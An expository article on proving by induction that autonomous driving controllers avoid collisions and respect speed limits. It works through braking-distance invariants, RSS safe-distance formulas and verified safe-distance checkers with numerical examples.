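# Proving by induction that an autonomous driving controller avoids collisions and obeys traffic rules

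## Proving safety by induction over states

A driving controller is the part of an automated vehicle's software that decides, many times a second, how hard to accelerate or brake and how far to turn the wheels. Formal verification uses mathematical proof, often checked line by line by a computer, to show that a system meets a stated requirement. Induction is the main method of formal verification for driving controllers. The engineer finds a condition on the vehicle and its surroundings that is true when the journey starts, then proves that if it is true at one decision, it remains true through the next. The condition therefore holds for the whole journey, whatever its length. Programmers have used this method for decades to reason about loops, and it applies to a driving controller because the controller runs as a loop.

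### What the controller does

Autoware, an open-source driving platform widely used in research and on real vehicles, is a typical case. Its perception software turns sensor data into a model of the surroundings. Its planning software computes a path as a list of waypoints, each with a position, a heading and a speed. The controller turns that path into a steering angle and an acceleration. The vehicle carries these out and reports its new position and speed. One round of control lasts 0.03 seconds by default (Ishii, 2026, *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring*).

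Proofs usually cover only the middle of this chain. Bozga and Sifakis (2024) assume in *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* that a separate module has already solved perception and supplies an annotated map showing the roads, the signals, and the positions and speeds of obstacles. Given this map, their controller outputs a change of speed and the distance the vehicle travels during that change. The controller must ensure that the vehicle never hits anything or exceeds the local speed limit.

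A *state* is the collection of values that matter to the proof at one moment. In Bozga and Sifakis's model, it contains each vehicle's position, the route ahead of it, its speed and the local speed limit, and each traffic light's position, colour and time until the colour changes. A *step* is the change from the state at time t to the state at time t + Δt, where Δt can be the controller's decision period. The step includes everything that moves or changes in that period, including the other cars, so one state may have many possible successors. An *execution* is a sequence of states that begins in a permitted initial state, with each later state reached from the previous one by a step. A state is *reachable* if some execution arrives at it.

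An *invariant* is a condition that is true in every reachable state. In *Egocentric abstractions for modeling and safety verification of distributed cyber-physical systems*, Jeon and Mitra define it as a set of states that contains all the reachable ones. The two definitions are equivalent because each condition defines the set of states where it is true. If no state in that set is a collision, no execution contains a collision.

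### The three obligations

Nobody can list the reachable states of a car, because there are infinitely many. Induction avoids the list. Write Inv for the proposed condition. The proof has three parts:

1. Every permitted initial state satisfies Inv.
2. If a state satisfies Inv, every state that one step can lead to satisfies Inv.
3. Every state that satisfies Inv is free of collisions and speeding.

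A condition that meets the first two obligations is an *inductive invariant*. In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) prove all three obligations for a controller that must stop a car before a critical position. They use KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix discrete decisions with continuous motion. The same three obligations are the premises of the loop rule that Panja and Platzer (2026), in *Comparison Invariants for Verifying Control Invariance*, call the central reasoning principle for such systems.

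The argument that they suffice is short. The initial state satisfies Inv, so the state after one step does, so the state after two steps does, and so on along the execution. Each of these states is therefore safe. The length of the journey never enters the calculation, and a proof about one step of 0.03 seconds covers a drive of ten hours. (What happens *during* a step, while the car is moving and the controller is between decisions, needs an argument of its own.)

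The preservation obligation covers every state that satisfies Inv, including states the vehicle would never reach. The engineer therefore does not have to work out which states are reachable, but a statement that is true of every reachable state can still fail the test.

### A car and a wall

For a car in a single lane that ends at a wall, the obvious condition is "the gap to the wall is positive". It implies that the car has not hit the wall, and it holds initially if the car starts some way back.

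A car travelling at 20 m/s with 1 m left satisfies the condition, because the gap is positive. If the controller decides ten times a second and the brakes can manage 8 m/s², the car would travel 1.96 m in the next tenth of a second even under full braking. It would hit the wall, so no decision preserves the condition. Faster decisions do not prevent the collision. With Autoware's 0.03 seconds, the car has 40 cm left after one step but is still moving at nearly 20 m/s, and it hits the wall in the next step.

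The statement can still be true. If the controller always brakes in good time, the car never reaches a gap of 1 m at 20 m/s, and the gap stays positive in every reachable state. The lecture notes *Counterexamples To Induction* make the general point that a step that breaks a property does not rule out the property being an invariant. Here the property is true but too weak to be proved by induction on its own, because it constrains the gap but not the speed.

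Selvaraj and colleagues plot the car's state on a plane, with position on one axis and speed on the other. In the forbidden region, the car is still moving at or past the critical position. In the neighboring inadmissible region, the car has not yet entered a forbidden state, but the controller can no longer guarantee that it won't. All other states are admissible. The condition "the gap is positive" excludes the forbidden states but allows all the inadmissible ones. Derajić (2026) opens *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* with the same distinction, noting that a robot may be at a distance from an obstacle and yet be unable to avoid it because of its speed, its orientation or the obstacle's motion.

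The remedy is to *strengthen* the condition by replacing it with a more demanding one that is inductive and still implies the original. For the car, the natural candidate is that the gap is at least as long as the distance the car needs to stop. At 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s², that distance is 25 m, so the state with 1 m left no longer satisfies the condition and the proof need not deal with it. Course slides by Howell and Kapritsos (2022), in *Formal Verification of Systems Software*, show the result as nested sets, with the reachable states inside the inductive invariant, which is itself inside the safe states. The middle set may contain many states that never occur, as long as it is closed, meaning that no step leads out of it.

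Whether a condition needs strengthening depends on the model of the vehicle. Panja and Platzer work through a cruise-control example in which the condition is that the distance to the car in front is at least some minimum. They ask whether this condition is *control invariant*, meaning that from every state satisfying it, at least one available input keeps it true. It is, even without accounting for braking distance, because in their model the controller sets the speed directly and can set it to zero at once. The example illustrates their proof rule, but a guarantee for a car with mass requires adding speed to the state and finding a stronger condition. The control-invariance check is still useful, because if no available decision preserves a condition, a better controller won't help and the engineer should change the condition first.

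A proof can also strengthen its invariant in steps. To prove that a car on a three-lane highway does not collide, Jeon and Mitra first show that every car's speed stays between zero and a maximum, and that a timer for the car's reaction never exceeds the longest permitted delay. They then use both facts as lemmas to prove that the car keeps enough distance from the one in front.

### A vehicle in a crosswind

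*The Use of a Formal Simulator to Verify a Simple Real Time Control Program*, by Boyer, Green and Moore, gives an early example of a complete proof of this kind that is small enough to check by hand. They used a theorem prover to verify the controller of a vehicle that should follow a straight line while a variable crosswind pushes it sideways. Imandra, which makes a more recent prover, has published a version of the proof.

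All quantities are whole numbers. The state consists of the wind speed w, the vehicle's sideways position y and the sideways speed v that the controller has built up. In each sampling interval the wind changes by −1, 0 or 1, and the vehicle then moves sideways by the new wind speed plus v. The controller receives only which side of the line the vehicle is on now and which side it was on one interval ago. It codes the sides as −1, 0 and 1, and adds −3 × (side now) + 2 × (side before) to v. Both w and v may grow without limit.

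The claim is that a vehicle starting on the line in still air never strays more than 3 units from it. As with the wall, the claim is true and not inductive. A vehicle at y = 3 with w + v = 5 is within bounds, and one interval later it is at least 7 units off. The strengthened condition therefore restricts the drift, w + v, along with the position:

| Position y | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
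| Permitted drift w + v | 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 3 | −1, 0, 1 | −3, −2 | −2, −1 | −1 |

The table's thirteen pairs include the starting pair (0, 0), and none has a position beyond 3. The proof must still show that every step from a pair in the table leads to a pair in the table. With three possible changes of wind, there are 39 cases to check. From (−1, 3), for example, a rising wind moves the vehicle by 4 to y = 3. Because the vehicle has crossed from the negative to the positive side, the controller adds −3 − 2 = −5. The drift becomes 4 − 5 = −1, and (3, −1) is in the table. The other 38 cases also lead to pairs in the table. The prover then extends the one-step theorem to wind histories of any length.

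This toy example shows what makes a good invariant. The wind and the vehicle's own speed can each take infinitely many values, but the proof works because only their sum matters. Finding the thirteen pairs takes thought, after which checking them is routine.

### Test runs and planned trajectories

Over 20 intervals there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, different wind histories. A test campaign samples only some of them, so even if the vehicle stays on course in a million runs, extending that result to the rest takes a statistical argument, as it does for mileage on real roads. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) point out in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* that tests and simulations can find bugs but cannot show that there are none, while a proof covers every execution of the model. A proof can also leave quantities such as the maximum speed as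 symbols, and so cover a family of controllers.

The proof applies only to the model, and Mitsch and colleagues add that it cannot show whether the model is realistic. In the crosswind example, suppose the wind rises by one unit, holds for an interval and then jumps by two, which the model does not allow. The vehicle ends up 4 units off course. The theorem is still correct, but it does not cover this case because the wind broke the model's assumptions.

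Many planners instead compute a trajectory for the next few seconds, check that it hits nothing, and drive its first part before planning again. *Studying the Impact of Semi-Cooperative Drivers on Overall Highway Flow* (2023) points out that a plan can be free of collisions over its whole horizon and still lead to one just afterwards. Suppose the car from before looks one second ahead and the wall is 21 m away. A plan to continue at 20 m/s passes the check because it ends 1 m short of the wall. But the car needs 25 m to stop, so the collision was already unavoidable when the plan passed. The paper adds a penalty for risky speeds at the end of the plan, which makes such plans rarer but doesn't rule them out.

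A stronger fix is to constrain where a plan may end. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* (2021) assumes a set of safe states in which a known policy can keep the vehicle safe indefinitely, and has the vehicle plan to reach that set within the horizon. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) checks trajectories by explicit induction. Each candidate plan has an intended part, which lasts one planning step, and a fail-safe part that leads from there to a safe state. The planner accepts the plan only if both parts avoid every position that other road users could reach. If the check fails, the planner adjusts the intended part, and in the worst case it follows the fail-safe part of the previous plan. The inductive invariant is that the vehicle always has a verified way to reach a safe state. The horizon is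 still finite, but its length now depends on how long the vehicle needs to reach a safe state.

### Safety and progress

A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies every requirement so far, because it starts with a positive gap and zero speed, and every step preserves both. Computer scientists therefore distinguish two kinds of requirement, and *SMT-based Model Checking of Transition Systems* (Bourke, 2023) gives their standard definitions. A *safety* property requires that something bad never happens, while a *liveness* property, or progress property, requires that something good eventually happens. The induction over states described above proves safety properties.

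The right progress property is hard to specify. *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark* (2018) requires every car's position along the road to grow without bound, to exclude a traffic policy under which no car moves. A policy that moves one car at a time could still meet this requirement. The paper concludes that choosing the exact constraints depends on experience or simulation, outside the formal method.

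Ishii proves a safety theorem and a liveness theorem for a simplified model of the Autoware controller. The safety theorem establishes that, in every execution, the vehicle stays within a narrow band around the arc to its next waypoint and has an acceptable speed if it gets there. The model has no obstacles, and "safety" is used in the logical sense, for any property that something never happens. The liveness theorem is weaker, because it establishes only that *some* sequence of accelerations brings the vehicle to the waypoint. It does not establish that Autoware chooses such a sequence, which Ishii investigates separately by monitoring simulated drives.

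Bourke points out that a claim that something "eventually" happens becomes a safety property once it has a time limit, because missing the limit is an observable bad event. Boyer, Green and Moore prove a theorem of this kind: if the wind stays steady for at least four intervals, the vehicle returns to its line and remains there while the wind holds. From position 0 with a drift of 1, the vehicle goes to 1, −1, 2 and then 0, which takes all four intervals. For a car waiting to join a busy road, there may be no such limit, because the traffic may never leave it a gap.

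## Safe braking distance as an invariant

The proposed invariant for the car and the wall is that the gap between them is at least the stopping distance. We still need a formula for that distance and a proof that the controller can preserve the invariant.

Suppose the brakes slow the car at a constant rate b. From speed v, the car takes v/b seconds to stop. Its speed falls evenly from v to zero, so it averages v/2 on the way and covers

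B(v) = (v/2) × (v/b) = v²/2b.

B is the *braking function*. The value of b depends on both the road and the vehicle, and ice lowers it sharply. The *free distance* F is the distance from the front of the car to the nearest obstacle in its lane. We assume for now that the obstacle is stationary. The proposed inductive invariant is B(v) ≤ F.

Full braking preserves the invariant B(v) ≤ F, where B(v) = v²/2b is the stopping distance and F is the free distance ahead. In one step of length Δt, the braking car covers vΔt − ½bΔt² and its speed falls to v − bΔt. Its new stopping distance is (v − bΔt)²/2b = v²/2b − vΔt + ½bΔt². The stopping distance and F have both shrunk by the distance the car covered, so the margin F − B(v) is unchanged. If the car comes to rest before the step ends, it has covered B(v) in total, which is at most F.

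The other two obligations have short proofs. A car at rest has B(0) = 0, so the condition holds whenever the car starts from rest behind the obstacle. Because B(v) is never negative, F is never negative either, so the car never drives into the obstacle. The car may stop just touching the obstacle, but subtracting a small buffer from F would prevent this.

### One decision at 20 m/s

A car with b = 5 m/s² is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 45 m, and its controller decides every half second. The stopping distance is 40 m, so the invariant holds with 5 m to spare. To test a decision, the controller adds the distance the car would cover in the next half second to the stopping distance from its new speed. The total must not exceed 45 m.

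| Decision | Distance covered | New speed | New stopping distance | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 10.25 m | 21 m/s | 44.1 m | 54.35 m |
| Coast at constant speed | 10 m | 20 m/s | 40 m | 50 m |
| Brake at 5 m/s² | 9.375 m | 17.5 m/s | 30.625 m | 40 m |

The controller brakes instead of accelerating or coasting. This leaves a gap of 35.625 m and a stopping distance of 30.625 m, so the car keeps its 5 m margin.

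Coasting fails even though the car has room to stop at the moment of the decision, because the car travels 10 m in the half second before the controller can choose again. With Autoware's period of 0.03 seconds, the car would travel only 60 cm in one step of coasting, so the controller could allow it here.

Any deceleration of about 2.43 m/s² or more keeps the total within 45 m, so the controller can brake less than fully for comfort. It can choose any decision that the invariant does not rule out. Full braking becomes compulsory only when the gap equals the stopping distance.

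### A controller with a ladder of speeds

*Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles* (Wang, Li and Sifakis, 2020) builds a controller on this invariant. It describes the vehicle by two functions computed in advance: B(V, v), the distance the vehicle covers while braking from speed V to speed v, and A(V, v), the distance it covers while accelerating from V to v. The proof does not assume constant braking and needs no other model of the engine or tyres. It does require the distances to add up, so braking from 20 to 10 m/s and then from 10 m/s to rest must take the same distance as braking from 20 m/s to rest without interruption. Brakes that need a moment to build up pressure each time they are applied would violate this requirement.

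Their first theorem generalises the calculation above. If B(v) ≤ F at the start, and the controller can always choose a speed such that F falls by no more than B(v) does, the vehicle is always safe. Full braking achieves this if the obstacle stands still or moves away, but may not if it is coming towards the vehicle.

A car could satisfy that theorem by driving very slowly, so Wang and colleagues also ask how fast it may go. They have the car accelerate to the highest speed from which it can still stop in time, and then brake. With constant acceleration a, constant braking b and free distance F, a car that starts at speed V can reach a top speed v given by v² = b(V² + 2aF)/(a + b). For V = 20 m/s, a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and F = 60 m, v is about 21.4 m/s.

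For general functions A and B, finding the top speed in real time can be expensive. The controller therefore uses a finite list of speeds, v₀ = 0 < v₁ < … < vₙ, and two thresholds for each:

- Bᵢ = B(vᵢ), the distance needed to stop from vᵢ.
- Dᵢ = A(vᵢ₋₁, vᵢ) + B(vᵢ), the distance needed to speed up from the level below and then stop.

At speed vᵢ, the vehicle moves up a level when F reaches Dᵢ₊₁, moves down a level when F falls to Bᵢ, and otherwise holds its speed. With acceleration and braking both at 2 m/s², the thresholds for eight levels are:

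| Speed vᵢ (m/s) | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 24 | 28 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bᵢ (m) | 4 | 16 | 36 | 64 | 100 | 144 | 196 | 256 |
| Dᵢ (m) | 8 | 28 | 56 | 92 | 136 | 188 | 248 | 316 |

The safety proof is by induction on the speed levels. At the lowest level, the vehicle starts moving only when it has at least D₁ = 8 m free ahead. Reaching 4 m/s takes 4 m, which leaves at least the 4 m it needs to stop.

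Suppose the vehicle is safe at vᵢ whenever F is at least Bᵢ. It accelerates to vᵢ₊₁ only when F is at least Dᵢ₊₁, so F is still at least Bᵢ₊₁ when it reaches that speed. It holds vᵢ₊₁ while F stays above Bᵢ₊₁ and brakes to vᵢ when F falls to Bᵢ₊₁. Since Bᵢ₊₁ is the distance needed to brake from vᵢ₊₁ to vᵢ plus Bᵢ, F is at least Bᵢ when the vehicle reaches vᵢ, which is safe by assumption.

For example, a vehicle travelling at 16 m/s towards a wall 136 m away accelerates to 20 m/s over 36 m. This leaves 100 m, exactly the threshold for braking. The vehicle immediately slows to 16 m/s with 64 m left, then to 12 m/s with 36 m left, and so on through the lower speeds until it stops at the wall.

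This version assumes that the controller measures F continuously. A real controller measures it once every period T, and the vehicle may cover up to vₙT between measurements. Wang and colleagues add this distance to the thresholds and have the controller brake when the reading lies between Bᵢ + vₙT and Bᵢ + 2vₙT. With a top speed of 32 m/s and a period of 0.02 seconds, this window is 64 cm wide. Successive readings cannot skip the window unless the obstacle itself moves closer. But if another car cuts in, the reading can fall below the window, where the braking rule as written does not apply. The proof excludes this case by assuming that F has no jumps. An implementation should drop the window's lower limit.

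Wang and colleagues tested the controller in Carla, an open-source driving simulator, behind a car whose speed swung between 0 and 28 m/s. In one set of runs, they counted only the gap to that car as free distance, as though it could stop instantly. When each swing took 10 seconds, the controlled car never exceeded 16 m/s and stayed at least about 57 m behind. With 30-second swings, it reached 20 m/s and came within about 20 m. In another setting, they added the front car's braking distance to the free distance, which lets the controlled car drive closer.

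### Following a car that can brake

A moving car ahead cannot stop instantly. If this leader brakes at a rate of at most c from speed u, it covers at least u²/(2c) before it stops. The follower can therefore measure its free distance to the point where the leader would come to rest under its hardest braking. That point stays still if the leader brakes at c and moves forward if it brakes less, so the follower can treat it as a wall.

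Two problems remain. The follower takes time to react, and the cars might touch while both are still moving.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) present Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules they developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. No car can guarantee that others will not hit it, so RSS aims to guarantee that a car never causes a collision. Its designers wanted a rule that a car can check now and that prevents later problems, including "butterfly effects", in which a harmless-looking action eventually leads to an accident. They chose the definitions so that an inductive proof would work.

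For two cars travelling in the same direction in one lane, the minimum safe distance is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2c,

or zero if this expression is negative. The symbols have these meanings:

- v is the follower's speed and u is the leader's.
- ρ is the response time, the longest the follower may take before it starts braking.
- a is the hardest the follower may accelerate during the response time.
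- b is the least braking the follower must then apply until it stops.
- c is the hardest braking the follower expects from the leader.

The rates a and b limit what the follower may do. The proof also assumes that the leader never brakes harder than c, and it no longer applies if the leader does.

The derivation assumes the worst behaviour that these limits allow. The leader brakes at c from the start, while the follower accelerates at a for the whole response time and then brakes at only b. Any other permitted behaviour puts the leader further forward or the follower further back at every moment, so it cannot cause a collision that the worst case avoids.

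During the response time ρ, the follower covers vρ + ½aρ² and reaches speed v + aρ. Braking from that speed takes another (v + aρ)²/2b. Meanwhile the leader covers u²/2c. The follower stops behind the leader if the initial gap exceeds d, the follower's total distance minus the leader's.

This calculation only compares where the cars stop. To exclude an earlier collision, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues assume that b is smaller than c, so the follower brakes less hard than the leader. While both cars move, the follower's speed relative to the leader's keeps rising, first at a + c and later at c − b. Once the follower is faster, it stays faster until it stops, so a gap that has started to narrow cannot widen again. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped, and the formula covers both moments. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, sets out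 the same argument as four patterns of the two speeds over time and stresses that it depends on b being smaller than c.

The earlier one-step check is a special case of the formula. With a stationary leader and a follower at 20 m/s, acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of 5 m/s² and a response time of half a second, the formula gives 54.35 m, the same total as the check gave for the decision to accelerate. The minimum distance therefore already allows for the follower's worst decision.

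Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The follower accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 5 m/s², while the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The follower covers 15.375 m during the response time and reaches 31.5 m/s, then needs another 99.225 m to stop, for a total of 114.6 m. The leader stops in 56.25 m, so the minimum distance is 58.35 m, a little under two seconds of travel at 30 m/s.

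If the leader could stop instantly, c would be infinite, the last term would be zero, and the follower would have to stay 114.6 m back. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject an infinite c because it treats every car ahead as stationary and does not allow a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to set reasonable values, since the values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

A shorter response time does not by itself permit a shorter gap. Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 seconds for response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, 4 m/s² for follower braking and 8 m/s² for leader braking. At 30 m/s, the safe distance is then 69.9 m, over 11 m more than before, because a follower that brakes comfortably needs more distance to stop.

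For cars heading towards each other in one lane, RSS has both cars brake, and the minimum distance is the sum of their stopping distances, including the distance they travel during their response times. If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, accelerate at 3 m/s² before braking, and then brake at 5 m/s², the minimum distance is 229.2 m. The rules allow different braking rates for the two cars, so that the one on the wrong side of the road has to brake harder.

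### The induction over dangerous situations

The minimum distance determines when the follower must act, and RSS also specifies what the follower must do. A situation is *dangerous* when the gap is not safe. From the moment a situation becomes dangerous, the follower must make a *proper response*. During the response time ρ, it may do anything except accelerate harder than a. After that, it must brake at b or harder for as long as the situation is dangerous. If it has stopped and the situation is still dangerous, it must not drive off.

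The claim is that a follower that always makes the proper response never hits the leader, provided the leader never brakes harder than c and neither car reverses. The proof constructs a sequence of times 0 = t₀ ≤ t₁ < t₂ < … such that, for every i ≥ 1, no collision occurs between tᵢ₋₁ and tᵢ, and the situation at tᵢ is not dangerous.

Let t₁ be the moment when the follower first drives off. It stood still until then, so it cannot have run into anyone. The proper response forbids it from driving off in a dangerous situation, so the situation at t₁ is not dangerous.

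For the inductive step, suppose both properties hold up to time tᵢ, and let s be the first later moment, if any, when the situation becomes dangerous. The gap would have to become unsafe before it could close, so the cars do not collide between tᵢ and s. If there is no such s, they never collide, and the proof is complete.

At time s the gap has just become unsafe, and the follower begins its proper response. Let e be the first moment after s when either the situation is no longer dangerous or the follower has stopped. Between s and e, the follower does what the definition of the minimum distance requires, so the cars do not collide.

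If the situation is no longer dangerous at e, let tᵢ₊₁ = e. If the follower has halted in a situation that is still dangerous, let tᵢ₊₁ be the moment when it next drives off. It cannot run into the leader while it stands still, and it may drive off only once the danger is over. Both properties therefore hold for tᵢ₊₁. (If it never drives off again, there is nothing left to prove.)

This induction moves from one safe moment to the next, and many control decisions may lie between them. The condition that holds throughout is that either the situation is not dangerous or the follower is carrying out a proper response that it began in time. "The situation is not dangerous" alone is not an inductive invariant for single steps, since the rules allow it to become false. Expressing the full condition requires the state to record how long ago the danger began, much as Jeon and Mitra's highway model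 includes a reaction timer. The proof also needs the times tᵢ to extend over the whole journey. They could fail to do so only if the situation switched between safe and dangerous infinitely often within a finite time.

The two-car argument extends to a car with several neighbours. The proper response to each neighbour sets an upper limit on the car's acceleration, so obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this could fail if the rules also required a leading car to speed up when another approached fast from behind. A car between two others might then have to accelerate for one and brake for the other, and the proof would have to consider all the vehicles together.

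### A follower with better brakes

The RSS derivation assumed that b is smaller than c. An engineer may be tempted to choose b larger than c for a car with good brakes behind a heavy lorry, especially since Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest a larger b for automated cars, which can brake more effectively than human drivers.

For simplicity, suppose both vehicles brake at the same instant, the follower from 30 m/s at 8 m/s² and the leader from 20 m/s at 4 m/s². The follower needs 56.25 m to stop and the leader needs 50 m, so the formula gives a minimum distance of 6.25 m. With an initial gap of 10 m, the follower's stopping point lies 3.75 m behind the leader's.

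The cars nevertheless collide after 1.38 seconds, while the follower is still 4.5 m/s faster. The follower starts out faster but brakes harder, so the gap would narrow until the speeds were equal, after 2.5 seconds, and then widen. The formula does not account for the gap at the moment when it would be smallest.

Setting c no lower than b avoids the problem. With c also set to 8 m/s², the formula gives 31.25 m. This is safe even though the leader can brake at only 4 m/s², because gentler braking keeps it further ahead, but it is far more than necessary. While both cars brake, the gap after t seconds is the initial gap minus (v − u)t plus ½(b − c)t². Its smallest value is the initial gap minus (v − u)²/(2(b − c)). With c equal to the leader's actual limit of 4 m/s², any initial gap above 12.5 m would have been enough.

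The Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep enough distance from the vehicle in front in case it suddenly brakes, but does not specify how much. *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi, Immler and Althoff, 2016) derives this distance with the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL. The paper assumes the follower reacts instantly and compares the follower's stopping point with the leader's initial position and stopping point.

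If the follower would stop short of the leader's initial position, the cars do not collide. If it would stop at or beyond the leader's stopping point, they must collide. If it would stop between those two points, they collide exactly when four conditions hold: the leader brakes less hard than the follower, the leader is slower, the follower would stop first, and the initial gap is at most (v − u)²/(2(b − c)). The example with the 10 m gap meets all four.

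Rizaldi (2019), in *Formal specification, monitoring, and verification of autonomous vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, adds a reaction time, during which the follower keeps its speed. The possibilities are then:

| Where the follower would stop | Situation at the end of the reaction time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Short of the leader's initial position | Any | No collision |
| At or beyond the leader's stopping point | Any | Collision |
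| Between those two points | The follower has already reached the leader | Collision |
| Between those two points | The leader is already beyond the follower's stopping point | No collision |
| Between those two points | The leader is ahead of the follower, but not beyond its stopping point | Depends on the gap during braking |

For the last row, Rizaldi reapplies the four conditions to the positions and speeds at the end of the reaction time. With a reaction time of half a second, the follower in the example needs an initial gap of more than 23.5 m. Comparing only the stopping points would give 21.25 m.

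This extra calculation is not always necessary when the follower can brake harder than the leader. Rizaldi runs the check on two vehicles from recorded highway traffic, with a reaction time of one second. The follower travels at 13.7 m/s and brakes at 7.84 m/s², and the leader travels at 11.8 m/s and brakes at 6.86 m/s². The leader would stop first, so comparing their stopping points is enough. The required gap is 15.6 m, and the actual gap is 20.4 m.

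Most of the earlier formulas that Rizaldi reviews compare only the stopping points, and many assume that both vehicles brake equally well. Wilson's 2001 graphical analysis is an exception. Loos and colleagues took the stopping-point formula as an axiom when they verified a cruise controller. Rizaldi proves that axiom and notes that their guarantee still depends on the vehicles having equal brakes.

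In the computer-checked archived proof *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules*, Rizaldi and Immler (2026) show that the check succeeds exactly when its assumptions about the inputs hold and the two cars never collide. This result holds for a follower that keeps its speed while it reacts and then brakes fully. For the two cars at 30 m/s with braking of 5 and 8 m/s², the check requires 48.75 m and RSS requires 58.35 m. RSS requires 9.6 m more because it allows the follower to accelerate during the response time. A follower that was speeding up when the leader braked could pass the check at 50 m and still collide.

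Rizaldi and colleagues tested the 2016 version on 3.9 million records of human driving on US Highway 101, and 99.74% passed. The check assumed no reaction time, so this figure describes how automated cars with instant reactions would have fared in the drivers' place. A version that accounts for measurement error accepts a range for each input and certifies a record only if it can prove that every value in the range is safe. When the researchers raised the uncertainty from 2⁻⁷ to 2⁻³, the share of records it certified fell from 99.05% to 90.92%, though the uncertified records were not necessarily unsafe.

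The exact version took 169 seconds for the whole data set, or about 43 microseconds per record, which is fast enough to run inside a control loop. *SanDRA* (2025) applies a similar distance rule, from the German traffic code, to a planner in which a large language model proposes driving decisions. *SanDRA* checks the rule in a separate verification step because a language model might misinterpret a rule in its prompt.

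## Speed limits, signs and traffic lights as conditions on the state

An invariant for speed limits has to take in limits that the car has not reached yet. Requiring only that the car's speed never exceed the limit at its current position fails the preservation test, for the same reason as "the gap to the wall is positive". A car doing 100 km/h one metre before a 50 km/h sign is obeying the law, but it will break the law within a second whatever the controller decides.

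### Slowing down in time

Suppose a limit V starts at distance d ahead. A car that brakes to a standstill from speed v needs the distance B(v). On the way it passes through speed V, and from there it needs B(V). Slowing from v to V therefore takes B(v) − B(V), and the car can meet the limit if

B(v) ≤ d + B(V).

Bozga and Sifakis call this condition *controllability*. The subtraction assumes that braking distances are additive, as in Wang and colleagues' controller. If V is zero, the condition becomes B(v) ≤ d, which is the braking invariant for a wall. If d is zero, it becomes B(v) ≤ B(V), which means v ≤ V because stopping distance grows with speed. The same formula therefore covers the current speed limit, a limit further ahead and a stop line. Full braking preserves the condition because B(v) and d shrink by the same amount.

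A route usually has several speed limits, so the controller works with a list of pairs (dᵢ, Vᵢ), where the limit Vᵢ applies from distance dᵢ along the vehicle's planned route until the next entry. The vehicle must satisfy the condition for every pair. The route is planned on a map, which *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2021) models as a directed graph whose edges are stretches of road with known lengths.

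The example sets a limit of 100 km/h now, a limit of 50 km/h after 40 m, and a stop after 140 m. The car can brake at 3.4 m/s² and accelerate at 2.5 m/s², and it decides once a second. Its stopping distance from speed v is B(v) = v²/2b, where b is the braking deceleration, so stopping from 50 km/h takes 28.4 m. The car's current stopping distance must therefore be at most 40 + 28.4 = 68.4 m to meet the 50 km/h limit, and at most 140 m to stop in time.

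| Speed now | Stopping distance | Controllable? | Total needed after one second at 2.5 m/s² | Still controllable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 10.2 m | Yes | 26.8 m | Yes |
| 60 km/h | 40.8 m | Yes | 71.9 m | No |
| 90 km/h | 91.9 m | No | – | – |

The car at 90 km/h is under its current limit and could stop well within 140 m. But it would pass the 50 km/h sign at 68 km/h even under full braking. The highest controllable speed at this point is about 78 km/h.

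The car at 60 km/h has room to spare, though not enough for full acceleration. After one second at 2.5 m/s² it would be doing 69 km/h with 22.1 m left before the sign, and slowing to 50 km/h would take 25.7 m. It can accelerate at no more than about 1.9 m/s². (Bozga and Sifakis's own braking function holds each deceleration for a full second, which makes the distances slightly longer but leads to the same verdicts.)

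### The speed control function and the follow policy

Bozga and Sifakis package this check as a *speed control function*, C. It takes the current speed and the list of limits and returns two numbers: Δv, the greatest change of speed the vehicle can make in the next period, and Δd, the distance it covers meanwhile. The result must meet three requirements:

- The new speed is within the limit that applies at the new position.
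- The vehicle is still controllable with respect to every limit that remains ahead.
- The vehicle has not passed a point where the limit is zero.

C has a value only if the vehicle is controllable to begin with. If it is, an acceptable choice always exists, because the vehicle can brake.

The policy *follow(p)* uses C to bring the vehicle as close to a position p as safety permits. The position p can be a stop line or the rear of another vehicle. The policy builds the list from the current limit, every speed sign before p, and a limit of zero at p, since the vehicle may have to stop there. It then drives according to C.

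Proposition 1 requires that, before each use of follow(p), the vehicle is within its current speed limit, controllable with respect to each speed sign before p, and able to stop by p. If these conditions hold, then afterwards the vehicle is within the limit at its new position, controllable with respect to each sign still ahead, and able to stop by p from its new position and speed.

The conditions that hold after each decision are the ones the next decision requires. The vehicle can therefore apply the policy repeatedly as long as p stays where it is or moves forward, and Proposition 1 serves as the preservation step of an induction. New speed signs do not invalidate the induction. If the road ahead looks empty, the vehicle follows the furthest point it can see, so a sign that comes into view later lies beyond the point where the vehicle could already stop.

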